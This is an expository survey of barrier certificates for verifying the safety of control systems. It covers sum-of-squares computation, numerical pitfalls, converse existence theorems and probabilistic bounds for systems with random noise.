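The second step kept B unchanged but proved safety for a disturbance 125 times larger, because B no longer had to decrease everywhere. However, alternation isn't guaranteed to find the best answer. Prajna and Jadbabaie warn that it may stop at a local optimum, where any improvement would require changing both groups of unknowns together.

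### How the matrices grow

A Gram matrix for a polynomial of degree 2k in n variables has one row for each monomial of degree at most k. For a quartic, the matrix has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 rows, and matching coefficients gives one linear equation for each monomial of degree at most four.

| Variables | Side of the Gram matrix | Linear equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 10 | 66 | 1,001 |
| 50 | 1,326 | 316,251 |

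Standard interior-point solvers store a dense matrix with a row and a column for each equation. At eight bytes per entry, the matrix takes about 8 megabytes for 10 variables and 800 gigabytes for 50.

For a fixed degree, the size of the Gram matrix grows polynomially with the number of state variables, whereas the size of a grid grows exponentially. For the drone with twelve state variables, a quartic has a 91 × 91 Gram matrix. But B′ often has a higher degree than B. If B is quartic and the dynamics are cubic, B′ has degree six and its Gram matrix is 455 × 455.

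If many coefficients are zero, one can often leave out some of the monomials, using a rule Parrilo describes. A stricter test that takes less computation requires each diagonal entry of Q to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This guarantees that Q is positive semidefinite, and linear programming can enforce it. In the example F, only t = 1 meets this condition, so the test still succeeds, but for some other polynomials it fails even though a sum of squares exists.

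### Approximate answers

Semidefinite solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so their answers satisfy the equations only approximately, and the errors can produce a false certificate. Dai and colleagues ran the software package SOSTOOLS on the system x₁′ = 2x₁ − x₁x₂, x₂′ = 2x₁² − x₂. It reported success with no numerical problems, but a plot showed the system crossing the supposed barrier into the region with the unsafe states. In their experience, errors grow with the size of the matrix and the degree of B.

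A small error is harmless if the conditions hold with some margin. In the example F, t = 1.001 works as well as t = 1. Parrilo's decomposition uses t = 3, which is at the edge of the permitted range, so t = 3.001 makes the matrix invalid.

The certificate worked by hand has room to spare on the initial and unsafe states, but B′ is zero at the origin. Every certificate has this problem at a resting point, because nothing changes there. The condition B′ ≤ −λB can help. With λ = 1,

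−B′ − B = x₁² + x₂² + 1

which is at least 1 everywhere.

Dai and colleagues check their certificates afterwards with an exact algebraic method, which took between 0.2 and 20.5 seconds on four examples. They report that a check usually takes a few seconds for polynomials of degree at most six in fewer than five variables, but the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Platzer, Quesel and Ruemmer compared several exact methods for such problems and described the complexity of the classical ones as a major obstacle in real applications such as cars and aircraft.

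Panja and Platzer (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Safety Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems*, search for the certificate and an algebraic proof of its validity in a single semidefinite program. Suppose that P = −B − σg must never be negative. If P were negative at some x, the number s = 1/√(−P) would solve the equation

1 + s²P = 0

But if P is a sum of squares, the left-hand side is 1 plus a sum of squares and cannot be zero. More generally, by the Real Nullstellensatz, a system of polynomial equations has no real solution exactly when one can multiply the equations by polynomials and add the results to get an equation that sets 1 plus a sum of squares equal to zero.

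After solving the program, Panja and Platzer round the entries of the Gram matrix to fractions and check again that it is positive semidefinite. In exact arithmetic, this check is much easier than proving a polynomial inequality from scratch. They conclude that their method removes the need for verification after synthesis. They demonstrate it on four examples but give no running times, and the algebraic proof they show covers only the condition on the initial states. A complete proof also needs exact Gram matrices for the other two conditions, and the rounded numbers must still satisfy the polynomial identities exactly.

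### Certificates that a fixed degree misses

If the solver finds no certificate, the system may still be safe. The failure shows only that no certificate exists with the chosen degrees for B and the multipliers, and even this is subject to numerical error.

Raising the degree of B takes a lot of computation, so a weaker condition is often a better choice. In three examples, Dai and colleagues reduced the degree from 8 to 6, from 6 to 4 and from 4 to 2 by using their nonlinear conditions, in two cases with a pair of functions. The searches took two to three times as long but still finished in under five seconds. In a fourth example, the exponential-type condition gave no certificate, but a pair of functions of degree 8 proved safety after a 36-second search. A neural network can also replace the polynomial, though this requires different verification methods.

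Mihai Putinar proved in 1993 that multipliers of a high enough degree suffice whenever the polynomial is strictly positive on the region and the region's description includes an inequality that limits |x|. His theorem does not give the required degree in advance.

For unbounded regions, there may be no suitable multipliers of any degree. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains*, consider x′ = x with initial states x³ ≥ 0 and unsafe states x ≤ −1. The function B = −x is a certificate, because a state that starts at or above zero never becomes negative. The condition on the initial states requires sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ with

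x = σ₀ + σ₁x³

At x = 0, this gives σ₀ = 0. Every polynomial whose square appears in σ₀ must then be divisible by x, so σ₀ has no terms of degree below two. σ₁x³ has none either, so the two cannot add up to x. The way one writes the region matters, because the multiplier 1 works if the same initial states are described by x ≥ 0.

Wu and colleagues add a variable and map the unbounded region onto part of a sphere, which is bounded, so that Putinar's theorem applies. They prove that, under a mild technical condition, their formulation misses no polynomial certificate if it allows an arbitrarily small violation of the inequalities. Because of this allowance, its solutions still need a separate check. In their tests, the new formulations were more effective than the usual one and about as efficient.

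### Systems that are not polynomial

A robot with heading θ and speed v moves at v·cos θ in one direction and v·sin θ in the other, and neither expression is a polynomial in the state. One remedy is to treat c = cos θ and s = sin θ as new state variables. If the robot turns at rate ω, the chain rule gives

c′ = −sω and s′ = cω

The equations are now polynomial, with no approximation error. The equation c² + s² = 1 restricts the new variables to values that correspond to real headings, and it enters the semidefinite program through a multiplier. This technique, called polynomial lifting, dates from the 2000s.

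For other functions, the polynomial constraints may not capture the whole relation. For example, y = e^x implies y > 0, but no polynomial equation links y to x. The certificate must then cover combinations of x and y that never occur, which can make a certificate harder to find. *A Semialgebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis* (2025) treats systems with trigonometric dynamics and limited inputs, with case studies on a drone and a power converter.

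*Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja et al., 2026) compares lifting with the main alternative, which divides the range of headings into sectors and replaces sine and cosine with straight lines in each. The lines are off by up to 0.21 with four sectors and 0.019 with sixteen. The certificate must hold for every possible error in every sector, which means 16 conditions on B′ for four sectors and 64 for sixteen. Lifting needs only one condition, but the extra variable raises the number of coefficients in a quartic B from 126 to 210 for a five-variable model of a turning vehicle, and from 210 to 330 for a six-variable model of a drone flying in a vertical plane.

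Both models had to avoid a disc-shaped obstacle. The search alternated between a quartic B and a controller because their coefficients multiply each other. Each new certified set had to contain the previous one. The table gives the computing time and the share of 10,000 random states inside the certified set, both taken at the point where further steps brought little improvement.

| Method | Vehicle | Drone |
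|---|---|---|
| 4 sectors | 45.3% in 6.1 min | 49.4% in 35.4 min |
| 16 sectors | 51.1% in 32.8 min | 51.9% in 170.3 min |
| Lifting | 55.9% in 5.9 min | 56.0% in 114.4 min |

Lifting certified the most states on both models, although on the drone it took about three times as long as the method with four sectors. The shares of certified states do not measure how close each method came to the viability kernel, which is the best possible result. Chaubey and colleagues rechecked all the certificates after the search, raising the degree of the multipliers until every certificate passed, at degree 12. These checks also used sums of squares, so they do not replace a proof in exact arithmetic.

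They also tested a method that builds several certificates one after another, each for a fixed input, and takes the union of the certified sets. With 1,000 sample states to guide the search, lifting covered more than 99% of the test states on both models, using 7 certificates for the vehicle and 6 for the drone. The version with sectors covered 97.7% for the vehicle with 26 certificates and 94.4% for the drone with 15. Lifting also cut the solver time from 1.89 to 0.20 minutes for the vehicle and from 1.79 to 0.43 minutes for the drone.

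## Does every safe system have a certificate?

When a search for a certificate fails, an engineer can raise the degree and try again, but this can succeed only if a certificate exists. A converse theorem shows that one exists whenever the system is safe. Without such a theorem, a safe system might have no certificate of any degree. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *On Converse Zeroing Barrier Functions* that one should confirm existence before searching.

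In every safe system, the states reachable from the initial states form an invariant set that contains the initial states and no unsafe ones. In discrete time, every safe system therefore has a certificate, as long as B may be discontinuous. B can be 0 on the reachable set and 1 everywhere else. No step leads out of the set, so B never increases, and it is 1 at every unsafe state. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) describes the existence of a certificate as necessary and sufficient for safety in discrete time. In continuous time, however, the conditions involve the derivative of B, and this B has no derivative at the edge of the reachable set, where it jumps.

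### Certificates and flows on a graph

Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, introduce their converse theorem with a system that has only four states. It can move from state 1 to state 2, and from state 2 to state 3 or state 4. It starts in state 1, and state 4 is unsafe. A certificate gives each state a number so that no move increases the number:

B₂ ≤ B₁, B₃ ≤ B₂, B₄ ≤ B₂

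It must also satisfy B₄ > B₁. We can look for one by maximizing B₄ − B₁ subject to the three inequalities, which is a linear program. Doubling all four numbers doubles the difference, so the maximum is either zero or infinite. Here it is zero, because B₄ ≤ B₂ ≤ B₁.

Every linear program has a dual program, and in this case the dual describes a flow. Its unknowns are the amounts of fluid ρ₁₂, ρ₂₃ and ρ₂₄ that move between the states. One unit enters at state 1, one unit leaves at state 4, and none disappears on the way:

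ρ₁₂ = 1, ρ₁₂ = ρ₂₃ + ρ₂₄, ρ₂₃ = 0, ρ₂₄ = 1

The only solution sends one unit from state 1 through state 2 to state 4, which is the path that makes the system unsafe.

By the duality theorem of linear programming, the dual has a solution whenever the maximum is finite. So if there is no certificate, fluid can flow from the initial state to the unsafe one, and it must follow some path. Every safe system of this kind therefore has a certificate. For example, if we reverse the last move so that it leads from state 4 to state 2, no path reaches state 4. The dual then has no solution, and B₁ = B₂ = B₃ = 0 with B₄ = 1 is a certificate.

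### From the graph to differential equations

For a differential equation x′ = f(x), the fluid moves through the state space with velocity f. Three measures describe it, each of which assigns an amount to every region. The measure ψ₀ shows where fluid enters among the initial states, ψᵤ shows where it leaves among the unsafe states, and ρ shows how much fluid each part of X contains. One unit enters and one unit leaves per unit of time. The fluid must also satisfy a conservation law:

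∇·(ρf) = ψ₀ − ψᵤ

The left-hand side is the net rate at which fluid flows away from a point.

The theorem assumes that f is continuously differentiable and that the initial set, the unsafe set and X are compact. It also assumes that some continuously differentiable function B̃ satisfies B̃′ < 0 throughout X. Under these assumptions, a continuously differentiable certificate with B′ ≤ 0 throughout X exists if and only if no trajectory leads from an initial state to an unsafe one while staying in X.

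To prove that safety implies that a certificate exists, Prajna and Rantzer suppose that there is none. For each function, they use the margins by which it satisfies the conditions as coordinates. The margins that functions can achieve form a convex set, and so do the margins that a certificate needs. Without a certificate, these two sets are disjoint, and the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a hyperplane that separates them. The hyperplane's coefficients give the measures ψ₀, ψᵤ and ρ.

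Without the extra premise, the hyperplane might describe fluid that circulates without entering or leaving. Such a flow would not show that the system can reach an unsafe state. B̃ falls along every trajectory, so its average over the circulating fluid would have to fall. But this average cannot change in a steady circulation, so B̃ rules out this case.

It remains to show that if there is a flow from the initial states to the unsafe ones, then some trajectory is unsafe. Let Z be the set of all states reachable from a slightly enlarged initial set. Trajectories never leave Z, so no fluid flows out of it. If Z contained no unsafe states, one unit of fluid would enter it per unit of time and none would leave, which is impossible in a steady flow. Z therefore contains an unsafe state, however small the enlargement. Letting the enlargement shrink to zero gives an unsafe trajectory from the initial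 set itself, and a similar argument shows that this trajectory stays in X.

### Resting points and cycles

At a resting point, f is zero, so B̃′ = ∇B̃·f is zero for every function B̃. The theorem therefore does not apply if X contains a resting point. Maghenem and Sanfelice point out that it also excludes cycles, because B̃ returns to its starting value after each lap.

The premise implies that every trajectory eventually leaves X. Since X is compact, B̃ falls at or above some fixed positive rate, so it would drop below its minimum on X if a trajectory stayed there too long. Conversely, Prajna and Rantzer show that a suitable B̃ exists if every trajectory leaves a neighbourhood of X at least once within some fixed time. For a car that rolls towards the wall at a constant speed between 10 and 20 m/s, the gap d can serve as B̃, because it shrinks by at least 10 metres every second.

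This is a serious restriction, since engineers often want a controller to bring the system to rest. Prajna and Rantzer work around it by removing from X a region around the resting point that contains no initial or unsafe states. If trajectories cannot enter this region, or cannot leave it, none can pass through it from an initial state to an unsafe one, so the certificate still proves safety for the original sets.

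The theorem applies, for example, to the earlier system x₁′ = −x₁ + x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂, in which every trajectory approaches the origin. Suppose the system starts in the disc of radius 0.5 around (2, 0), and the unsafe states form the disc of radius 0.5 around (0, 4). We can take X to be the ring of states between 1.5 and 4.5 from the origin, where the squared distance from the origin serves as B̃. Trajectories that enter the disc inside the ring never leave that disc, and trajectories that start in the ring never reach the region outside the ring, so a certificate on the ring exists exactly when the system is safe.

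The workaround fails if the system can start at the origin, as it can in the earlier version of this example. That version still has the certificate B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, so a certificate can exist even when the premise does not hold.

### Safe systems without certificates

The gentle driver shows that some additional premise is necessary. Suppose the car starts 100 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and that touching the wall now counts as unsafe. The gap is d = 100e^(−0.2t), which approaches zero but never reaches it, so the system is safe. A continuous certificate B would have to be at most zero along the whole trajectory and, by continuity, also at the trajectory's limit, d = 0, v = 0, which is unsafe. So no continuous function of the state can prove this system safe, whatever inequality we choose for B′.

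Maghenem and Sanfelice give an example in which the trajectory doesn't approach the unsafe states at all. The state circles the origin at a constant rate, while its distance r from the origin follows

r′ = r² sin²(1/r)

This rate is zero at r = 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on. A state on one of these circles stays on it forever, and a state between two of them spirals outwards. The system starts at the origin, where it rests, and every other state is unsafe.

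A continuous certificate with B′ ≤ 0 would be constant on each circle, because it cannot rise along a trajectory and must return to the same value after each lap. Its value on a circle could not exceed its value on the next circle inside, because trajectories spiral outward from the inner circle towards the outer one. The circles shrink towards the origin, where B ≤ 0, so by continuity B ≤ 0 on every circle. But B must be positive on the circles because they are unsafe, so no such certificate exists.

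A weaker inequality is enough for this system. The function B = r² is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and it satisfies

B′ = 2r sin²(1/r)·B ≤ 2rB

This is the condition B′ ≤ −λB with λ = −2r, so B proves safety. Whether a safe system has a certificate can therefore depend on which inequality the certificate must satisfy.

Maghenem and Sanfelice instead keep the requirement that B never increases and let it depend on time, an idea they take from converse theorems for Lyapunov functions. Their B(t, x) is the closest the system comes to the initial set when followed backwards from x for t units of time. In a safe system, B is positive at every unsafe state, because no trajectory from the initial set leads there. B never increases along a trajectory, because it covers a longer stretch of the past as time passes. If f is locally Lipschitz, the initial set is closed and trajectories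 do not blow up, the system is safe if and only if it has a time-dependent certificate of this kind. The result also covers the gentle driver, but computing B requires following trajectories backwards for arbitrarily long times.

### Robust safety

The gentle driver's safety has no margin, since even the weakest steady tailwind would push the car into the wall. Several converse theorems exclude such cases by requiring robust safety. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, defines an ε-solution as a motion x(t) with

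|x′(t) − f(x(t))| ≤ ε for all t ≥ 0

The system is robustly safe if, for some ε > 0, no ε-solution from an initial state reaches an unsafe state. If touching the wall counts as unsafe, the gentle driver is therefore safe but not robustly safe.

Rafael Wisniewski and Christoffer Sloth had already used robustness in a converse theorem published in 2016. Their definition requires that no trajectory lead from near the initial set to near the unsafe set, even if it can switch to another trajectory at resting points and cycles. A system fails this requirement if, for example, one trajectory runs from an initial state towards an unstable resting point and another runs from that point to an unsafe state. A small push near the resting point could then move the state from the first trajectory to the second.

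Their theorem applies to Morse–Smale systems on a compact state space. These systems have finitely many resting points and cycles, and small changes to f do not alter the overall pattern of trajectories. The proof replaces B̃ with a Meyer function, which decreases along trajectories except at the resting points and cycles. The theorem therefore allows resting points and cycles, unlike Prajna and Rantzer's.

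Ratschan removes the restriction to Morse–Smale systems. If f is smooth, the system is robustly safe, the set of safe states is bounded, and the initial and unsafe sets are disjoint even with their boundaries included, then there is a certificate with B′ < 0 wherever B = 0.

The proof uses the set Ω of all states that ε-solutions reach from the initial set. For example, suppose x′ = −x, with initial states |x| ≤ 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The disturbance can push the state arbitrarily close to 0.2 without reaching it, so Ω is the set |x| < 0.2. An undisturbed trajectory can cross the boundary of Ω only once, on its way in. If it crossed twice, a small disturbance could steer a state from inside Ω to outside it, which is impossible.

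Let B(x) be the time until the undisturbed trajectory from x crosses the boundary, counted as negative if it has already crossed. B falls at rate 1 along trajectories. In the example, B = ln(5|x|), so a state at 0.25 enters Ω after about 0.22 units of time. Robust safety makes B continuous near the boundary. Ratschan uses a theorem from 1969 to replace B with a smooth function near the boundary, then extends that function to the whole space.

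Liu (2022), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, found a gap in this proof. The proof uses the claim that the boundary of Ω contains no unsafe states, but this does not follow from the assumptions. In the example, if the states with |x| ≥ 0.2 are unsafe, no ε-solution reaches them, yet the boundary of Ω is unsafe. Here a smaller ε, such as 0.15, avoids the problem. Liu instead assumes that neither Ω nor its boundary contains unsafe states.

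Liu then shows that Ω attracts nearby states under every disturbance limit below ε. If a state just outside Ω could stay outside, a slightly larger disturbance could steer the system there from inside Ω. A converse Lyapunov theorem therefore gives a function that is zero on Ω and decreases along trajectories outside it. Subtracting a small constant from this function gives a barrier certificate, which also works for the disturbed system up to any chosen limit below ε. Liu also proves a discrete-time version with a continuous B.

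If f is globally Lipschitz, Liu's theorem does not require the safe states to form a bounded set, provided that Ω stays some distance away from the unsafe states. This matters for another example from Maghenem and Sanfelice:

x₁′ = −x₁ − 10x₂

x₂′ = x₁

The system starts in the unit disc, and the states with x₂ ≥ 2 are unsafe. The function B = x₁²/10 + x₂² − 1 is a certificate, with B′ = −x₁²/5. But Prajna and Rantzer's theorem does not apply because the system can start at its resting point, Wisniewski and Sloth's does not apply because the state space is not compact, and Ratschan's does not apply because the set of safe states is unbounded. Liu's theorem applies because f is linear and the system is robustly safe.

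*A converse robust-safety theorem for differential inclusions* (2025) proves that a differential inclusion x′ ∈ F(x) is robustly safe if and only if it has a certificate. *On a Strong Robust-Safety Notion for Differential Inclusions* (2022) uses a stronger definition of robustness, which removes the need for F to be continuous. Maghenem and Sanfelice consider the converse problem not yet fully answered for hybrid systems. Their time-dependent certificates extend to these systems if B may be discontinuous, but guaranteeing a continuous or smooth B is harder.

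### Existence and computation

Later work sometimes leaves out the premises. For example, *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023), which searches for certificates by computer, describes them as known to exist for any safe system. Even when a theorem applies, it gives neither the degree of a polynomial certificate nor a practical way to find one.

Under Prajna and Rantzer's assumptions, every safe system has a polynomial certificate. Subtracting a small constant from B and adding a small multiple of B̃ makes all three conditions hold strictly. A polynomial that approximates this function and its gradient closely enough on the compact set X then satisfies them too. If f is polynomial, and polynomial inequalities that include a bound on |x| describe the sets, Putinar's theorem guarantees that the multipliers exist. In exact arithmetic, a search that keeps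 raising the degrees would eventually find a certificate for any such safe system. But nobody knows in advance how long it would take, and for an unsafe system it would never end.

The required degree can also be arbitrarily high. In the earlier tank example, the water level rises from 0 towards 2 m but never reaches it, so the tank is safe for any overflow level above 2 m. A certificate with B′ ≤ 0 has its lowest value at 2 m but must be higher at the overflow level than at the start, which is possible for a polynomial of degree two only if the overflow level is above 4 m. As the overflow level approaches 2 m, the required degree grows without limit. If the condition is B′ ≤ −B instead, a linear function is always enough.

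Other restrictions on B can exclude every certificate. For large systems made of connected parts, *Formal Verification of Continuous Systems* (Sloth, 2012) looks for certificates that are sums of functions, each of which depends on only one part. This makes the search manageable for systems with many variables, but it misses some safe systems. Consider two variables that never change, with initial states (0, 0) and (1, 1) and unsafe states (0, 1) and (1, 0). The system is trivially safe, and (x₁ − x₂)² − ½ is a certificate. But any function of the form b₁(x₁) + b₂(x₂) has the same total over the two initial states as over the two unsafe states. A certificate would need the first total to be at most zero and the second to be positive, so no certificate has this form.

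The converse proofs do not provide a practical method either, because they build B from reachable sets or trajectories that are usually as hard to compute as the answer itself. Ratschan shows that finite times suffice when the system is robustly safe and the safe states form a bounded set, which reduces this difficulty. The construction follows all ε-solutions for a long enough time, then continues for any further period with the disturbance limit halved. No disturbance up to ε/2 can push the system out of the set of states reached.

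For x′ = −x with initial states |x| ≤ 0.05 and ε = 0.2, about 0.41 units of time are enough. By then a disturbance of at most 0.2 can have pushed the state as far as 0.1 from zero, and a disturbance of at most 0.1 cannot push it further. The theorem does not give this time in general. Liu leaves open whether every system that is safe under disturbances up to δ has a computable certificate for every smaller limit.

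## Certificates for systems with random disturbances

The certificates so far must hold whatever values the disturbance takes from a known set. This approach doesn't work for noise without a hard limit. Engineers often model gusts or sensor errors with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, under which large values are rare but any value is possible.

The system x⁺ = x/2 + w, where w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, pulls the state towards zero. But if the safe states are |x| ≤ 4, a single large w can take it from any safe state to an unsafe one. The probability of this is smallest at x = 0, where it is about 0.000063. The probability of staying safe for n steps is therefore at most 0.999937ⁿ, which is below 0.2% after 100,000 steps (less than three hours at ten steps per second).

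Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, note that almost every trajectory of any system x⁺ = g(x) + w with Gaussian noise w also eventually leaves a bounded safe set. A bounded set can be invariant only if the noise fades at some states or acts in only some directions. Prajna therefore considers it more natural to bound the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state.

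Even with bounded noise, the probability of staying safe forever can be zero from every initial state. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, study systems x⁺ = f(x, w) with a continuous f, a compact safe set and independent disturbances from a compact set W, every part of which has positive probability. They prove that, from some initial state, the system can stay safe forever with positive probability if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which no disturbance in W can push the state out of.

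To see why, let p(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from x, and suppose its largest value M is positive. From a state where p = M, the average of p at the next state is also M. Since p never exceeds M, it must equal M at the next state with probability one. The states with p = M therefore form a set that the system almost surely never leaves. This set is closed, and the disturbances come arbitrarily close to every value in W, so no value in W leads out of the set.

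The earlier system x⁺ = 2x + u + w had an empty kernel for |w| ≤ 0.6. If w is random noise whose distribution covers that whole range, the state eventually leaves |x| ≤ 3 with probability one under any continuous feedback rule.

### A function that does not rise on average

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never more than its current value. A gambler's money in a casino is an example because no bet has a positive expected gain, even though the gambler may win some bets.

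In the deterministic conditions, B changed sign between the initial and the unsafe states. Here B is never negative, and the value 1 marks the unsafe states:

B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x

B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x

B(x) ≤ γ for every initial state x

E[B(x⁺)] ≤ B(x) for every state x that is not unsafe

E stands for the expected value over the disturbance. Under these conditions, the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state is at most γ.

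To prove this, we freeze each trajectory when it enters the unsafe set. B then stays constant along that trajectory, so the expected value of B still never rises and is at most γ after n steps. Since B is at least 1 on the frozen trajectories and at least zero on the others, this expected value is at least the probability of having reached the unsafe set within n steps. That probability is therefore at most γ. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set is also at most γ.

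The general form of this argument is Ville's inequality, which some authors credit to Doob. By this inequality, the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at B(x₀) ever reaches λ is at most B(x₀)/λ.

Suppose x⁺ = (w − ½)x, where w is uniform between −1 and 1, and the safe states are |x| ≤ 1. A worst-case analysis can certify only x = 0, because |x| grows by half at every step if w is always −1. But B = x⁴ is a supermartingale, since the expected value of (w − ½)⁴ is 0.7625, which is less than 1. The probability of ever leaving the safe set is therefore at most 0.0001 for a state that starts at 0.1, and at most 0.6561 for one that starts at 0.9.

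Harold Kushner developed such functions in the 1960s to study the stability of random systems, and his 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control* contains the main inequalities. Prajna, Jadbabaie and George Pappas turned them into a computational method for verifying safety in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) and in the 2007 journal article *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. All the conditions are linear in B and γ, so for polynomial systems a sum-of-squares program can search for the B with the smallest γ. Earlier methods approximated the probability on a grid or by simulation, without a guaranteed bound on the error.

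### Noise in continuous time

In a stochastic differential equation, noise pushes the state continually in random directions. If noise of strength σ acts on x₂ only, the condition on the expected value becomes

∇B·f + ½σ²·∂²B/∂x₂² ≤ 0

The second term arises because random pushes that average to zero still change the average value of a curved function. For example, (x + s)² and (x − s)² average to x² + s², so equally likely pushes of size s in either direction raise x² on average.

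Prajna's first example is a weight on a stiffening spring with friction:

x₁′ = x₂

x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂ − 0.5x₁³ + noise of strength σ

The weight starts within 0.1 of (−2, 0), and the states with x₂ ≥ 2.25 are unsafe. Without noise the system is safe. The table gives the bound γ that Prajna computed for polynomials B of different degrees.

| Noise strength σ | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 | Degree 10 |
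|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.771 |
| 0.25 | 0.848 | 0.616 | 0.472 | 0.412 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.450 | 0.257 | 0.157 |

At σ = 0.1, allowing a wider choice of B lowers the bound for the same system from 0.824 to 0.157, so most of the 0.824 came from the earlier restriction on B, not actual risk. Prajna doesn't estimate the true probabilities, so the gap between 0.157 and the true value is unknown.

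The bounds also do not cover all future time, because Prajna stops the process when it comes within 0.5 of the origin or leaves a box around the region. Without the stop near the origin, the noise would keep disturbing the resting weight and eventually drive it into the unsafe states, so no bound below 1 could be valid.

A second example needs no such stop at the origin because its noise shrinks in proportion to x₂. The system switches at random between a mode that heads straight for the origin and one that oscillates through the unsafe region. Each mode has its own function, and the condition on the expected value also averages over the possible switches. With degree-10 polynomials, Prajna bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe region by 0.346, 0.145 and 0.069 when the system leaves the oscillating mode at rates of 10, 20 and 30 per unit of time.

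### Bounds for a limited time

*Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) points out that the supermartingale condition presupposes a kind of stability, so a suitable B may not exist. For example, the system x⁺ = x/2 + w leaves |x| ≤ 4 with probability one, so every valid γ is at least 1.

The usual remedy limits the claim to T steps and lets B rise a little:

E[B(x⁺)] ≤ B(x) + c

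Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake introduced this relaxation to barrier certificates in 2012, and functions that satisfy the relaxed condition are called c-martingales. The only change to the earlier proof is that the expected value of B can now grow by up to c at each step. After T steps it is therefore at most γ + cT, which also bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) states the theorem in this discrete-time form.

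With γ = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and T = 500, the bound is

0.01 + 0.0001 × 500 = 0.06

Five sixths of the 0.06 bound comes from the drift c. At ten steps per second, 500 steps last 50 seconds. After 9,900 steps, or 16.5 minutes, the bound reaches 1 and gives no information. Keeping it at 0.06 for an hour would require c to be about 0.0000014.

Part of this growth is real, since unbounded noise makes an exit more likely as time passes. The rest depends on the choice of B. For x⁺ = x/2 + w with B = x²/16, B is 0 at x = 0 and its expected value one step later is 1/16, so c is 0.0625 and the bound is useless after 16 steps. The function x⁴/256 is flatter near zero and needs a c of only 0.014, though the actual chance of leaving is still far lower, at about 0.0005 per step.

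### Tightening the bound

Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, use a condition of Kushner's that takes account of the system's pull towards safety:

E[B(x⁺)] ≤ qB(x) + c, with 0 < q ≤ 1

If q + c ≤ 1, the probability of reaching the unsafe set within T steps is at most

1 − (1 − γ)(1 − c)ᵀ

On average, the margin 1 − B then keeps at least a fraction 1 − c of its value at each step. With the numbers above, the bound is 0.058 after 500 steps, only slightly below 0.06, but after 9,900 steps it is 0.63 instead of 1.

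Another relaxation lets the expected value of B rise by up to c in a single step but not over any k consecutive steps. This restores a guarantee for all time, and *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) builds on it. B is a supermartingale when sampled every k steps. There are k such sequences, one for each starting step, and their initial expected values are at most γ, γ + c, and so on. Applying Ville's inequality to each and adding the results bounds the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set by kγ + ck(k − 1)/2. With γ = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and k = 5, this bound is 0.051.

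Chen, Li and Yin (*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, 2025) compare certificates with dynamic programming, which computes the exact unsafe probability backwards from the final step. A certificate is valid if its bound never falls below the exact value during this computation. The exact value is always 1 on unsafe states, so older conditions kept the bound at 1 or more there by requiring q + c ≥ 1. Chen and colleagues instead check the bound itself on those states, and show that checking it at the start and end of the horizon is enough. They also allow q above 1.

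The new condition was tested on the system x⁺ = (w − ½)x, starting at −0.9. The exact probability of leaving |x| ≤ 1 within 50 steps is 0.2321. The best upper bound from the new condition is 0.5891, while the best older one is 0.5903. The gain is larger when q is poorly chosen. At q ≈ 0.99, the new bound is 0.5915 and the older one is 0.7428. Since the user must fix q in advance, the new condition mainly saves trial and error.

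All these bounds are far above the exact value because the state usually jumps well past the edge. From −0.9, it can reach 1.35 in one step, where a polynomial B may be much larger than 1, although the proof only needs B to be at least 1 there. The simple function B = |x|⁵ is a supermartingale here and does about as well as the computed ones, giving a bound of 0.5905 for all time.

The second example is a random walk whose steps have standard deviation 0.1. It starts within 0.1 of zero and must stay within 1 of zero for 20 steps. With B = x², γ = 0.01 and c = 0.01, so the c-martingale bound on the probability of leaving this range is γ + 20c = 0.21. The new conditions reduce the bound to 0.19, as did an earlier method that also allowed q above 1. The true probability is roughly 0.04.

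### When the noise distribution is unknown

All these bounds assume that the designer knows the distribution of the noise, because the expected value of B depends on it. In practice the designer usually has only a model fitted to measurements. For the random walk with B = x², c equals the variance of a step. If the true standard deviation is 0.12 instead of 0.10, the correct bound is 0.298, and the certificate for 0.21 is invalid.

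One response is to require the inequality for every distribution in an ambiguity set, which the designer believes contains the true distribution. For the random walk, the set might contain all distributions with mean zero and standard deviation at most 0.12. The bound of 0.298 then holds for all of them, whether or not they are normal. *A dynamic game approach to distributionally robust safety specifications for stochastic systems* (2017) treats the choice of distribution as an opponent's move and looks for the controller with the best worst-case probability of safety. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) replaces this calculation, which takes too much computation in high dimensions, with a barrier certificate that gives a lower bound on the probability. The guarantee applies only if the true distribution is in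 the ambiguity set, so a designer who estimates the set from data can be only as confident in the bound as in the estimate.

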